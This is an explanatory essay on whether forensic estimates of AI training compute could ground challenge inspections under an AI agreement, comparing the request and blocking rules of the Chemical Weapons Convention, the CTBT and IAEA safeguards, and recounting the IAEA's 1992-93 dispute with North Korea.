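# Forensic evidence from AI models as grounds for challenge inspections under AI agreements

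## What a challenge inspection is and how AI training is measured

A challenge inspection is one that a state can demand in another state, at short notice and at a place of its choosing, to settle a suspicion that the other state is breaking a treaty. The best-known version is in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has banned chemical weapons since 1997. Researchers have proposed international agreements that would limit the training of powerful AI models. A state could sign such an agreement and then train a forbidden model in secret, and secret violations are an old problem in arms control.

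A finished AI model carries traces of its training, and analysts can use them to estimate how much computing power the training took. Such a forensic compute estimate, made from the model without the developer's records, could be the first sign of a secret training run. Scholars have written little about whether it would be strong enough evidence to justify sending inspectors to a data centre. No agreement with inspection rights over AI is in force. The UN Scientific Advisory Board, a panel of independent scientists, treats an international system for checking AI developers as a technical prospect in its brief *Verification of Frontier AI*. Any answer therefore relies on analogies with older treaties and on what the forensic methods can do.

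### How a treaty checks compliance

Verification starts with states reporting on themselves. Under the *Chemical Weapons Convention*, each state had 30 days after joining to declare any chemical weapons it held, with their locations and quantities, and every chemical weapons production facility it had owned since 1946. Inspectors then visited the declared sites and monitored them until the weapons and plants were gone.

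The convention also covers the ordinary chemical industry, because many ingredients of chemical weapons have civilian uses. Member states file yearly declarations on the production and trade of listed chemicals. Britain gathers information from about 350 organisations for its declaration, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026). It filed its declaration for 2024 on 18 March 2025, within the required 90 days of the year's end. Britain received five routine inspections in 2025. Three were at plants making organic chemicals, and inspectors took samples for analysis at one of them. The other two were at Porton Down, the government's defence laboratory, which has a small facility for the most dangerous chemicals and a site for destroying old munitions.

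Some other states file their declarations late. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the convention, reports in *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) that only 76 of the 101 states that had filed for 2024 by the end of March 2026 had met the deadline. Because late filing is this common, a missing declaration is weak evidence of concealment.

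Routine inspections check what a state has declared. The American Chemical Society calls them "cooperative events", and states are told about them in advance. India's National Authority, which handles inspections there, gets at least 24, 48 or 120 hours' notice, depending on the type of plant. Only a sample of sites is inspected each year. In the mid-2010s the OPCW carried out 241 industry inspections a year, roughly one for every twenty of the more than 5,000 declared industrial sites.

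A larger gap is what states leave out of their declarations. In the *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026), the OPCW's head reported that 19 of the 26 problems its staff had identified in Syria's declarations since 2014 were still open. Inspectors also still have to visit and assess more than 100 locations that may have been involved in the former Syrian government's weapons programme. Scheduled visits to declared sites would not have covered these locations.

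Challenge inspections are meant to fill this gap. Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention gives every member the right to request an inspection of "any facility or location" under another member's control, whether or not anyone has declared it. The inspected state may get as little as 12 hours' notice before the team reaches its border. The requesting state must supply the information behind its concern and refrain from unfounded requests. The inspected state must let the team establish the relevant facts, but it may shield unrelated secrets under an arrangement known as managed access.

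States are supposed to talk first where they can. Under the convention's clarification procedure, the suspected state has ten days to answer questions, whether they come directly from another state or through the OPCW. But a state can request a challenge inspection without taking this step, for example if it fears that evidence will be removed.

Article VIII, *The Organization*, divides the handling of such a request between two institutions. The Technical Secretariat, made up of the Director-General, inspectors and other staff, processes declarations and carries out inspections. Its staff may not take instructions from any government. The Executive Council is a political body of 41 member states elected for two-year terms, with seats allocated by region and partly by the size of a country's chemical industry. The Council can vote to stop a challenge inspection. After an inspection, it reviews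 the inspectors' factual report and decides whether a breach occurred and whether the requesting state abused its right to request an inspection. Both bodies answer to the Conference, in which every member state has a seat.

The Secretariat cannot launch a challenge inspection. It may bring to the Council doubts that arise in its own verification work, but a government must take up any accusation from outside. In March 2026 the Director-General said that allegations of chemical weapons use in Sudan's civil war were of serious concern, but that the OPCW had received no sufficiently substantiated request and its staff had "no authority to act on its own initiative". By contrast, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, can itself seek a special inspection when the information it has from a state is not adequate. An AI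 agreement could follow either approach. Under the chemical weapons approach, a university laboratory with a striking estimate of a model's training would have to persuade a government to take it up before it could lead to an inspection.

### How analysts count training compute

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, the developer's chips run text through the model as tokens, each a word or part of a word, compare the model's predictions with the real text, and adjust the parameters slightly to reduce the error. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. The unit is the FLOP, a floating-point operation such as one addition or multiplication.

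For most language models a short formula gives a good approximation:

C ≈ 6ND

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) explain the six in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission. Running one token forward through the model takes about two operations per parameter. Working backward from the error to find how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

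The calculation counts only active parameters because many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks. For example, a hypothetical model with 600 billion parameters, of which 40 billion are active for any one token, trained on 15 trillion tokens, has a training compute of 6 × (4 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP. An analyst who used the total parameter count would get 5.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which is fifteen times too much. Under a compute cap of 10^25 FLOP, that mistake would make a lawful model appear to violate the cap.

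The formula works well with the right inputs. Meta published unusually full details about Llama 3.1 405B, and the formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for that model. A longer calculation, which also counts the work of handling long texts, gives 4.06 × 10^25. Erben and colleagues put the difference at about 6%.

They also describe a second, hardware-based method, which multiplies the number of chips by each chip's peak speed, the duration of the run, and the share of peak speed the chips reached in practice, typically 20% to 60% for language models. The two methods usually agree to within a factor of two. Meta used 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak speed of nearly 10^15 operations per second. At an assumed 40% of peak, a run of 4 × 10^25 FLOP would keep all of them busy for about ten weeks. An inspection is conceivable because a run of this size needs a building full of machines drawing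 power for months.

Both methods need inputs that a developer under suspicion would keep to itself. An outside analyst has no token count or chip logs, so has to infer the inputs.

There is also some dispute about which operations belong in the total. Erben and colleagues would count only computation that directly changes the parameters of the released model, which excludes abandoned experiments and the generation of artificial training text with other models. The EU's AI Act, however, lists generating such text among the activities that should count. An AI agreement would have to choose a definition, and the choice affects the forensic evidence. 6ND for a model omits the compute spent generating its training text, so under a broad definition even a perfect 6ND figure would be too low. An accuser could accept this error, since it favours the accused.

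### Having the weights and querying the model

A model's weights are the values its parameters hold at the end of training. They are stored as a file, and anyone who has the file has the model. Some developers publish their weights. Others keep them on their own servers and let customers use the model only through an interface that takes in text and returns text.

An analyst who has the weights can count the parameters directly. For a mixture of experts, the settings that come with the file show how many sub-networks each token uses, so N is close to a known quantity. The number of training tokens, D, is harder to determine because the file doesn't record it, so the analyst has to infer it from the statistical properties of the weights or from how well the model performs. An analyst who can only use the model through an interface has to infer both N and D from its answers, speed and price,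 and the company can limit the questions or swap in a different model from one day to the next. Training compute estimates for two models may therefore be evidence of quite different quality because of the analyst's access, apart from how accurate each method is.

Model weights found in one country may come from a training run in another. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), an early proposal for verifying limits on training, pointed out that people can copy weights undetectably and run the model on consumer hardware.

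### Compute thresholds in current law

Two laws use training compute as a threshold for regulation. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and so may pose systemic risk, once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Act provides for updating the threshold as the technology changes. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP. Developers of models above it must publish information about their models' safety and report serious incidents to the state. Llama 3.1 405B, trained with about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, is above the EU threshold but below California's.

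The thresholds in both laws determine who has extra duties, but neither law forbids a training run of any size. A compute cap in an international agreement might ban runs above it or allow them only after a declaration.

Both laws also rely initially on the developer's own calculations. Erben and colleagues note that a company could cheat on the European rule by reporting too low a figure or by not reporting the model at all. To catch underreporting, they suggest that regulators ask for both a parameter-based and a hardware-based figure and treat a gap of more than ten times as evidence of non-compliance. They concede that this would not expose a company that falsified both consistently. For direct proof, the regulator or a trusted third party would need access to the hardware. The UN Scientific Advisory Board likewise holds that self-reporting does not replace external oversight. AI regulation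 thus has something like the declarations of the chemical weapons treaty, but so far no international counterpart to its inspectors.

### From a model to a site

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the checking of an AI agreement into two tasks: confirming that states use large-scale computing as they declared, and ruling out undeclared large-scale uses. A forensic estimate could help with either task, but to support a request for a challenge inspection, it must be the first of four linked claims.

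The first is that the model exceeded the compute cap. This is the only one of the four that a forensic compute estimate addresses directly.

The next claim is that the run was undeclared. Looking in the register would not be enough to establish this, because the register would list training runs, and the accuser has a model. Someone has to show that no declared run could have produced that model, including runs that the developer declared under another name or with too low a figure. If the agreement banned all runs above the cap, they would only have to show that no exemption applied.

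The third claim is that the run took place in the accused state. A developer's nationality does not prove this, because companies rent computing power abroad. Erben and colleagues note that about 75% of data centres are outside Europe, which already complicates enforcement of EU law.

The last claim is that the run took place at this particular site. A challenge inspection goes to a location that the requesting state has named, so a correct suspicion about a country is of little use if the team goes to the wrong building. Few sites could host a large run, which narrows the search, but a developer determined to hide one could split the work among several providers.

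If each of the four claims were 80% likely given the ones before it, the probability that all four are true would be about 41%. That would be far too low to support a finding that a state had violated the agreement, but it may still be enough to justify an inspection. Under the chemical treaty, the purpose of an inspection is to clarify questions of possible non-compliance, so a state must be able to request one before it knows whether a violation occurred.

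## Treaty rules on requesting and blocking inspections

How much evidence a state needs to have another state inspected depends on the request filter, the rule that decides whether an inspection request goes ahead. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless the Executive Council stops it. Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), an inspection would go ahead only if that treaty's own Executive Council approved it. Under the IAEA's nuclear safeguards, the agency can start an inspection itself. An AI agreement could copy any of these rules, and a forensic compute estimate that led to an inspection under one might not under another.

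The UN General Assembly adopted the CTBT in 1996, but the treaty is not in force. All of 44 named states must ratify it first, as Chalmers and Wingo (2024) note in *Enforcing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*. No state has therefore ever made a real request for an inspection under its rules.

### Votes to stop an inspection and votes to approve one

Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, makes a challenge inspection hard to stop. The Council has 12 hours after receiving a request to decide against the inspection. It can do so only if it considers the request "frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope" of the convention, and only by a three-quarter majority of all its members. The Council has 41 members, so stopping an inspection takes 31 votes, and an abstention or absence helps the request as much as a vote in its favour.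 The requesting state and the accused state cannot take part in the decision.

The Council needs only a two-thirds majority, or 28 votes, for most matters of substance, and the OPCW reports that in practice it generally works by consensus. Blocking a challenge inspection is an exception that requires a higher majority, so a requesting state needs little support. If both parties to the dispute sit on the Council, 39 members can vote, and nine of them can save the request by not voting against it. The group of Western states has ten seats. A Western member that accused a Council member from outside the group could therefore rely on its nine partners alone, provided none of them voted against the request.

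The Council's discussions must not delay the inspection either. Preparations begin as soon as the request is in order, and inspectors could be on their way to the accused state while the Council is still voting.

The CTBT reverses the default by requiring the Council to approve an inspection before it can go ahead. The treaty's text appears as a schedule to the Government of Canada's *Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty Implementation Act* (1998). The Council would have 51 members and would have to decide within 96 hours of receiving a request. Approval takes at least 30 votes in favour. The requesting state and the state to be inspected may join the discussion but not vote. An abstention has the same effect as a vote against the request, because 30 votes are needed however many members vote.

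Six regions share the 51 seats. The three largest have ten, ten and nine seats, 29 in total, so no three regions could approve an inspection without votes from a fourth. The table compares the two rules when both the requesting and the accused state have a seat.

| | Chemical Weapons Convention | CTBT |
|---|---|---|
| Council members | 41 | 51 |
| Members who can vote | 39 | 49 |
| Votes that decide the matter | 31 to stop | 30 to approve |
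| Time limit | 12 hours | 96 hours |
| Fewest members who can save a request | 9 | 30 |
| Fewest members who can defeat it | 31 | 20 |

If a third of the eligible members supported a request, a third opposed it and a third abstained, the inspection would go ahead under the chemical weapons rule but not under the CTBT rule. The chemical weapons rule requires 31 votes to block an inspection, and only 13 members would have voted against it. The CTBT rule requires 30 votes to approve one, and only 16 or 17 would have voted in favour.

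After the CTBT council approves an inspection, the inspectors send a progress report within 25 days. The inspection continues unless a majority of all council members (26) votes within 72 hours to end it, so keeping an inspection going is easier than getting it approved. Drilling for samples requires approval by the same majority.

### What a request must contain

The details of a chemical weapons request are in Part X of the Verification Annex, the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*. The annexes bind states as firmly as the articles do, according to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*. Paragraph 4 lists what a request must include:

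- the state to inspect and, where the site is on another state's territory, the host state
- the point of entry
- the size and type of the site
- the concern about possible non-compliance
- the name of the requesting state's observer

The fourth item requires the most work. The requesting state must identify the provisions it thinks the other state may have broken, describe the nature and circumstances of the possible breach, and supply "all appropriate information" on which it bases its concern.

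The Director-General acknowledges the request within an hour and checks that it contains these items. If something is missing, the Director-General helps the requesting state correct the request. Nothing in Article IX or Part X authorises the Director-General to reject a complete request because the evidence looks weak.

The request does not have to give the site's location. The requesting state may name it later, as long as the Director-General can still give the accused state its 12 hours' notice. The Council has 12 hours from the request to stop an inspection, so its deadline could pass before it learns which site the inspectors will visit. When the requesting state names the site, it must give coordinates to the nearest second if possible, which is about 30 metres on the ground, and draw a perimeter at least 10 metres outside any building. For a data centre, this means identifying a particular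 building or campus.

A request under an AI agreement that followed this pattern would cite the clause that sets the compute cap, identify the model, attach the forensic compute estimate, and explain why the requesting state links the training run to the accused state. The word "appropriate" arguably lets the requesting state withhold some material, such as a document that would expose an informant.

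The CTBT gives a requesting state less discretion over what to include in its request. The treaty's protocol requires "all data upon which the request is based". The state must also estimate the place and time of the suspected explosion, with a possible margin of error for each, and report the result of any questions it put to the accused state or explain why it asked none.

The treaty also requires a request to rest on data from its International Monitoring System, on technical information from national technical means, or on both. A defector's testimony or a leaked memo could not be the basis of a request, however convincing it was.

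Under the protocol, the monitoring system is a worldwide network of 321 seismic, radionuclide, underwater-sound and low-frequency-sound stations. Every member would have equal access to the data. Any member could ask the system's data centre for expert help in identifying the source of an event, and other members could see the results. A council voting on an AI inspection request would have no such shared evidence unless the agreement created it, perhaps by assigning its own technical staff to repeat forensic estimates.

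A forensic compute estimate may not count as evidence under a rule like the CTBT's. National technical means usually refers to a state's own satellites, sensors and signals collection. A government laboratory's analysis of published weights might qualify, but a university's might not until a government repeated it. Using weights that a state had stolen would raise a further problem, because the CTBT admits national technical means only where their use is consistent with "generally recognized principles of international law". An AI agreement that copied this rule would need to list forensic estimates among the permitted sources.

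Chalmers and Wingo recount that some states negotiating the CTBT wanted to exclude information from national technical means from inspection requests, while others wanted to treat requests that relied on it differently. The final text admits it on equal terms with the shared data. Chalmers and Wingo point out that a practical difficulty remains, because a state may be unwilling to reveal how it got its information, and other states may not understand or trust it. Published weights largely avoid the first problem, because any government could download the file and repeat the calculation, although it would still have to trust the method.

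### Inspections that the IAEA starts itself

The IAEA's rules for states without nuclear weapons come from a model agreement, INFCIRC/153. Each state gives the agency information about its nuclear material, and inspectors check it. Paragraph 73 allows a special inspection if the agency concludes that the information available from the state, including its explanations and the results of routine inspections, "is not adequate for the Agency to fulfil its responsibilities". The agency does not have to show that a violation is likely.

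For AI, a forensic estimate would make this test much easier to meet. Suppose an agency estimated that a model took 4 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and no declared run seemed large enough to have produced it. The unexplained difference would be a reason to regard the declarations as inadequate, and the agency would not need to prove that any of them was false.

However, paragraph 77 requires the agency to consult the state at once, and the agency gets access to additional information or locations "in agreement with the State". A disagreement over whether the agency needs more access could last months. The state can take the question to the Board of Governors, a body of 35 member states. Either side can also take the dispute to a tribunal of three arbitrators, whose decisions bind both. If one side has not named its arbitrator after 30 days, the other can ask the President of the International Court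 of Justice to appoint one.

Paragraph 18 of the model agreement provides a faster route. After a report from the Director General, the Board can call on a state to act without delay, even during a dispute, if the Board decides that the action is "essential and urgent" for verifying that nuclear material has not gone into weapons. The Board tried this in 1993 to get inspectors into two North Korean sites, without success. Unlike the two treaties with executive councils, the model agreement sets no deadline in hours and no special majority for this decision.

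The discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme in 1991 showed how much the older rules could miss. It led to a long review of safeguards, which Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck (2010), in *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional*, trace through to the negotiations of 1996 and 1997. The IAEA's Board approved the resulting Model Additional Protocol in May 1997. States that accept it give the IAEA a much fuller declaration of their nuclear activities and broader rights of access, so the agency can look for undeclared activities as well as check declared ones.

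These visits are called complementary access, and the agency needs less of a reason for them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*, the agency may seek access, depending on the type of location, to make sure that a site has no undeclared material or activities, or to resolve a question about whether a declaration is correct and complete. At some locations, then, it needs no specific suspicion. But the protocol forbids blanket checks. PNNL's *A Retrospective of INFCIRCs 153 and 540*, a training resource from a US national laboratory, quotes the rule that the agency shall not "mechanistically or systematically" verify the extra declarations and has access "on a selective basis".

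The agency uses this right regularly. Hiroshima for Peace, a Japanese disarmament project, reports that the agency carried out 2,262 inspections, 676 checks of facility designs and 140 complementary accesses in one reporting period, as pandemic restrictions were easing. Under an AI agreement with a similar right, inspectors could visit a declared data centre over a modest discrepancy, without a formal accusation. The right would help less with a secret facility, because the broadest access applies to places that the state has declared.

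### How strong the evidence has to be

None of these texts sets a numerical evidence threshold, such as a probability of violation or a maximum measurement error. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires states to refrain from "unfounded" requests, and the CTBT from "unfounded or abusive" ones. The CTBT also requires verification to rest on "objective information". The IAEA model uses the terms "not adequate" and "essential and urgent".

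The treaties' wording still leads to different standards in practice. Under the chemical weapons rule, a request needs some foundation, but the Council cannot stop an inspection just because honest evidence is thin. A Council member who thought a case was weak would have to call it frivolous to vote against it. The CTBT lists no grounds on which members must approve or refuse a request, so evidence is sufficient if it persuades 30 governments.

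The CTBT's data centre would publish calculated values and uncertainties for each event it located, along with a numerical measure of how well the event met standard criteria for screening out earthquakes and other innocent causes. The protocol leaves the final judgement about what an event was to the member states, which would often have to decide without certainty. Chalmers and Wingo cite a British view that no remote method can show unambiguously that an underground event was a nuclear explosion.

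The CTBT's closest thing to a numerical standard is its limit on the inspection area, which may cover no more than 1,000 square kilometres. A circle of that size has a radius of about 18 kilometres. If the requesting state cannot locate an explosion to within that distance, inspectors might search the wrong area.

Paragraph 73 sets no statistical threshold, but the IAEA uses explicit ones in its routine accounting. Inspectors compare the nuclear material in a plant's books with the material they can measure. Some difference is expected because every measurement has an error. The *Safeguards Glossary* (IAEA, 2022) describes treating the difference as statistically significant if it is more than two or three standard deviations from zero, depending on how many false alarms the agency will accept. If the errors follow a normal distribution, an honest plant would exceed the two-deviation limit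 in about 4.6% of tests and the three-deviation limit in about 0.3%.

An AI agreement could adopt a limit of this kind. Suppose the standard error of a forensic method was a factor of two in either direction. With a compute cap of 10^25 FLOP, only estimates above 4 × 10^25 would be significant under a two-deviation rule, and only those above 8 × 10^25 under a three-deviation rule. Setting such a limit would require reliable knowledge of the error. The IAEA calculates its error figures from historical data, often from large numbers of paired measurements by plant operators and inspectors. A new AI inspectorate would have no comparable record at the start.

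A published limit would also help a developer cheat. A developer that knew of the two-deviation rule could train at three times the cap, and the estimate would cross the limit only about one time in three, if the method was unbiased and its errors were normally distributed on a logarithmic scale. The IAEA uses the term "diversion into MUF" (material unaccounted for) for the nuclear equivalent, in which a state removes an amount of material small enough for measurement error to hide. A statistical limit may therefore be useful for deciding when to ask a state for an explanation, but making it the only route to an inspection would be risky.

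### Sound requests blocked and abusive requests passed

A request filter can wrongly block a sound request or let an abusive one through. The earlier example, a case with a 41% chance of being right about both the model and the site, shows how the chemical weapons rule limits the first error. The inspection would almost certainly go ahead, because opponents would need 31 governments to declare within 12 hours that the request was frivolous, abusive or clearly out of scope.

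The same case could easily fail under the CTBT rule. Thirty Council members would have to vote for an inspection that would probably find nothing at that site, and some members might have trade or security ties with the accused state. Members that declined to support the request would not have to explain why. Chalmers and Wingo quote the US National Academy of Sciences, which conceded that the demands for evidence might be so high that the Council never calls an inspection.

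Under the IAEA's rules, a sound case for a special inspection may never reach a vote. The agency depends on states' cooperation for its everyday work, so it has reasons to avoid a confrontation, and no state can make the request in its place. In *The Case for an Immediate IAEA Special Inspection in Syria*, Heinonen (2010), who had run the agency's safeguards department until that year, argued that the agency was reluctant to use special inspections even when circumstances called for them, and that this reluctance damaged its authority.

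Abusive requests are the greater worry under the chemical weapons rule. A state might demand an inspection of a rival's data centre to learn about its chips or disrupt its work, and nine sympathetic or indifferent Council members could be enough to let the request through. Most of the protection against abuse comes afterwards, in the Council's review. If the Council finds abuse, it must examine whether the requesting state should bear any of the inspection's costs. That is the only specific penalty in Article IX, although the Council may also take other measures to redress the situation. A rich state might willingly pay those costs to see inside a competitor's facility.

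The CTBT's penalties are heavier. If the Council refuses a request because it is frivolous or abusive, or ends an inspection for that reason, it must decide whether to penalize the requesting state. It can make the state pay for the preparations and suspend its rights to request inspections and to serve on the Council. A request that fails only because too few members found the evidence convincing carries no penalty.

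Both treaties also treat abuse as a separate question from whether a violation occurred. A state that acted on an honest forensic estimate would therefore not be guilty of abuse merely because inspectors found nothing. Including the estimate's margin of error in the request would help the state show that it had not overstated its case.

An IAEA-style rule gives the most protection against abuse by a rival, because no government can start an inspection by itself. A hostile state could still pass misleading information to the agency, but it would have to deceive the agency's analysts to trigger an inspection.

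These results also depend on the size of the council. Only a few countries can train the largest models, so an AI agreement might begin with a handful of members. If a council of five included both the accuser and the accused, only the other three states could vote. Blocking an inspection by three-quarters of all members would take four votes, so the council could never do it. Approving one by the CTBT's share of votes, about 59%, would take three, so any one of those three states could block every request. Negotiators who borrowed either rule for a small agreement would have to change the thresholds or give the decision to an independent technical body.

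## Special inspections of nuclear sites and the evidence behind them

North Korea's case is the closest precedent for a forensic finding that leads to an inspection request. In 1992, the IAEA learned from laboratory analysis that something was wrong with the country's nuclear declaration, and it then had to work out which buildings to ask to see. Hans Blix, then the IAEA's Director General, set out the case in a briefing to the UN Security Council (IAEA, 1993).

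### Samples that did not match the declaration

North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, but its safeguards agreement with the IAEA came into force only in April 1992. On 4 May 1992 it sent the agency an initial report on its nuclear material and installations. The report listed the Radiochemical Laboratory, a nearly finished plant at Nyongbyon, the country's nuclear centre. North Korea said it had used the plant once, in 1990, to extract a small amount of plutonium from the damaged fuel rods of an experimental reactor.

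Inspectors took samples of the declared plutonium and of the waste left over from extracting it. Both contain a mix of isotopes (lighter and heavier forms of the same element) that depends on the fuel's history in the reactor, so plutonium and waste from a single batch should match. By July 1992 it was becoming clear that they did not. The mismatch pointed to plutonium that North Korea had not declared and waste that inspectors had not seen. Blix compared the samples to two gloves that don't match, and said there should be two more gloves somewhere. The analyses also suggested that North Korea had extracted plutonium several times instead of once.

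The agency could not tell from the analysis whether the undeclared plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms. This hardly mattered for its purposes, because any undeclared plutonium made North Korea's initial report incomplete. Under an AI agreement with a compute cap, the amount of compute would matter a great deal, since a secret training run below the cap might be lawful. A mismatch like North Korea's would be enough to justify an inspection only if states had to declare all their large runs, including those below the cap.

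North Korea does not seem to have expected the samples to reveal so much. In PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a set of recorded conversations, former IAEA staff recall that the agency had just gained new sampling technology through its work in Iraq. North Korea voluntarily let inspectors take the samples, and one former staff member says, "They didn't know how powerful it was."

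In March 1994, once North Korea knew what swabs could reveal, it refused to let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency take them from one area of the plant. Its foreign ministry said in a memorandum that the agency would only use such samples to "frame up" inconsistencies again (DPRK Foreign Ministry, 1994). AI developers could react in the same way. Once a forensic estimate had led to an inspection, a developer with something to hide would have good reason to stop publishing its model weights.

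### How satellite images pointed to two sites

The agency could look for the missing waste. Blix explained that a few kilograms of plutonium are no bigger than a fist, but each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste, which needs proper storage. Similarly, a secret AI model's weights fit on a few disks, but the data centre that trained it is hard to hide.

The agency also had information about sites at Nyongbyon that might hold waste. It said the information came from a third party, which North Korea identified as the United States. North Korea let two agency officials visit two sites in September 1992. They concluded that one had nothing to do with nuclear work, and the agency stopped pursuing it. The other was a building under military control, near the Radiochemical Laboratory. It appeared to have one storey, and the officials saw some military equipment inside.

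Satellite pictures taken during the building's construction showed a lower storey that landscaping had since hidden. Its layout strongly suggested waste disposal. Pictures from the autumn of 1992 showed another site with the obvious layout of a nuclear waste store. It was being covered with earth, the road to it had been removed, and trees and shrubs had been planted. The site closely resembled one the agency already knew at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. The former staff in PNNL's recordings say that Russia had supplied both, which helped analysts recognise the site.

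The samples showed that the declaration could not be right as it stood, but they did not show where the missing material was, so the agency could not have chosen a site to inspect from them alone. The images showed where to look and suggested concealment, which made an innocent mistake less likely. But they could not show what was under the ground, and without the samples they would have been evidence only of some landscaping around a military building. Even with both, one of the three sites the agency suspected turned out to be a false lead.

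The search was also easier than it would be for an AI model, whose weights do not show where to start looking. The samples came from a known plant, so the missing waste was probably nearby, and analysts could concentrate on one nuclear centre.

### From the request to the finding of non-compliance

Blix first tried to avoid a formal special inspection. At a meeting in Vienna that ended on 1 December 1992, he asked to visit the two remaining sites and take samples under an earlier invitation from North Korea's atomic energy minister, Choi Hak Gun. Blix thought this would be "less dramatic" than a special inspection. Choi replied that taking samples on such a visit would not be "normal", but did not refuse outright. Later messages brought no agreement. In January 1993 the agency warned that it might use its special inspection powers, sent a senior team to Pyongyang, and then sent inspectors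 for nearly two weeks of further discussion.

On 9 February 1993 Blix formally requested a special inspection. According to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), the agency asked for operating history and waste records that could explain the inconsistencies, and for access to the two sites to take samples. The request named both sites and came with a list of the main inconsistencies. By then about seven months had passed since the first signs of a mismatch.

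North Korea offered more talks but no access. Later that month Blix took the case to the Board of Governors, which met in closed session because the evidence included confidential safeguards data. Agency staff explained the inconsistencies and showed the satellite images. One of the former staff in PNNL's recordings recalls that the Board had never before been shown evidence against a particular state, and that the pictures of the buried site settled the matter. Anyone can see from such pictures that a road has disappeared, but few diplomats can judge an isotope ratio, and a compute estimate would be just as hard for them to judge.

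On 25 February the Board decided, without a vote, that access was "essential and urgent". North Korea replied on 10 March that it could not consider receiving inspectors during "Team Spirit", a joint US and South Korean military exercise over which it had declared a "state of semi-war". Two days later it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Board repeated its demand on 18 March. On 1 April, 51 days after the formal request, the Board found North Korea in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement and reported it to the Security Council.

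Blix's report to the Board based the finding of non-compliance on North Korea's denial of access and failure to cooperate, not on proof of secret plutonium. The Board separately found that the agency could not verify that no material had gone into weapons. So the forensic evidence only had to justify the request for an inspection, and North Korea's refusal was the violation. Blix also suggested a threshold of evidence for the request. He said a state could not rule out an inspection by calling a site military if there was "prima facie evidence" that the site was relevant, meaning evidence strong enough to act on unless someone rebuts it. A forensic estimate of training compute, combined with a plausible location for the training run, could meet that standard well before it could prove that the run broke the cap.

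But the inspection never happened. The Security Council called on North Korea to comply in May 1993, and in June the country suspended its withdrawal from the treaty. It then allowed only limited monitoring. In May 1994 it unloaded the experimental reactor's fuel in a way that kept inspectors from establishing the fuel's history, according to an IAEA fact sheet. That October it agreed with the United States to freeze its known facilities. By late 2001 the agency and North Korea had held 17 rounds of technical talks without progress on the key issues, and at the end of 2002 North Korea expelled the inspectors. The agency was never able to verify the 1992 declaration.

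### North Korea's objections to the evidence

North Korea first objected that the two sites were military and had no connection with its nuclear programme. The agency replied that it had no interest in their military functions and, at the building, only wanted to know what the space under the floor was for. It offered to discuss arrangements to protect military secrets, as long as inspectors could still take samples.

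The objection to outside intelligence was harder to answer. In January 1993 North Korea refused the visits partly because the agency had relied on a third party's information. The agency's team replied that its own samples and information from North Korea had already cast doubt on the declaration, so it could not ignore what it knew about the two sites. This was a strong answer because the agency had made the first finding itself and used the intelligence only to help decide where to look.

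An AI inspectorate could give the same answer if it had made the forensic estimate itself, but it would be in a weaker position if a rival government had supplied both the estimate and the location.

North Korea later went further and called the intelligence fabricated. As evidence, it cited a Japanese news agency's November 1990 report about faked satellite photographs, but that report could not have been about the pictures of the buried site, which date from the autumn of 1992. An inspection could also have exposed a forgery, since digging at the sites would have shown whether anything was there. In a 1994 memorandum, the DPRK Foreign Ministry also argued that using another country's intelligence was a breach because nothing in the IAEA's statute or the safeguards agreement provides for it, but the ministry did not cite a clause that forbids it.

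Some of North Korea's other complaints are harder to dismiss. In the memorandum, the ministry accused agency officials of passing confidential inspection data to the United States and its allies. It also claimed that the agency applied a double standard, because it had demanded a special inspection in North Korea after only six rounds of inspections but had never made an issue of other countries' weapons programmes after more than 100. In its statement of withdrawal from the treaty, the government warned that opening one military site would lead to a demand for another. A state with valuable AI data centres might have the same fears, even if it had nothing to hide.

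The agency replied in general terms that it applied safeguards objectively and impartially everywhere, but this did not satisfy North Korea. At talks in Pyongyang in September 1993, the North Korean delegation demanded that the agency apologise for acting on "false information from the third country", cancel the Board's resolutions and call the responsible staff to account. The IAEA's *Implementation of the Agreement between the Agency and the Democratic People's Republic* (1993) records that the North Koreans would not discuss the missing waste or access to the sites.

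### Romania and Syria

The IAEA carried out a special inspection in Romania in 1992. We can learn little from it about how strong evidence must be, because the state seems to have invited it. Blix told the Carnegie Endowment (2014) that he remembered the special inspections before North Korea's as being by invitation. He had thought that a demand from the agency would be legal but "somewhat dramatic". In his 1993 briefing, he said that the agency had never before taken this step against an undeclared site.

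Syria was a more serious test of the agency's willingness to use its powers. In September 2007 Israel bombed a building at Dair Alzour in eastern Syria that the United States later described as a nearly finished nuclear reactor. According to *Syria's Reactor* (Clawson and Schenker, 2008), Syria demolished what was left within days, bulldozed the site and put up a new building. Inspectors visited in June 2008 and their samples contained particles of man-made uranium, but Syria did not let them return.

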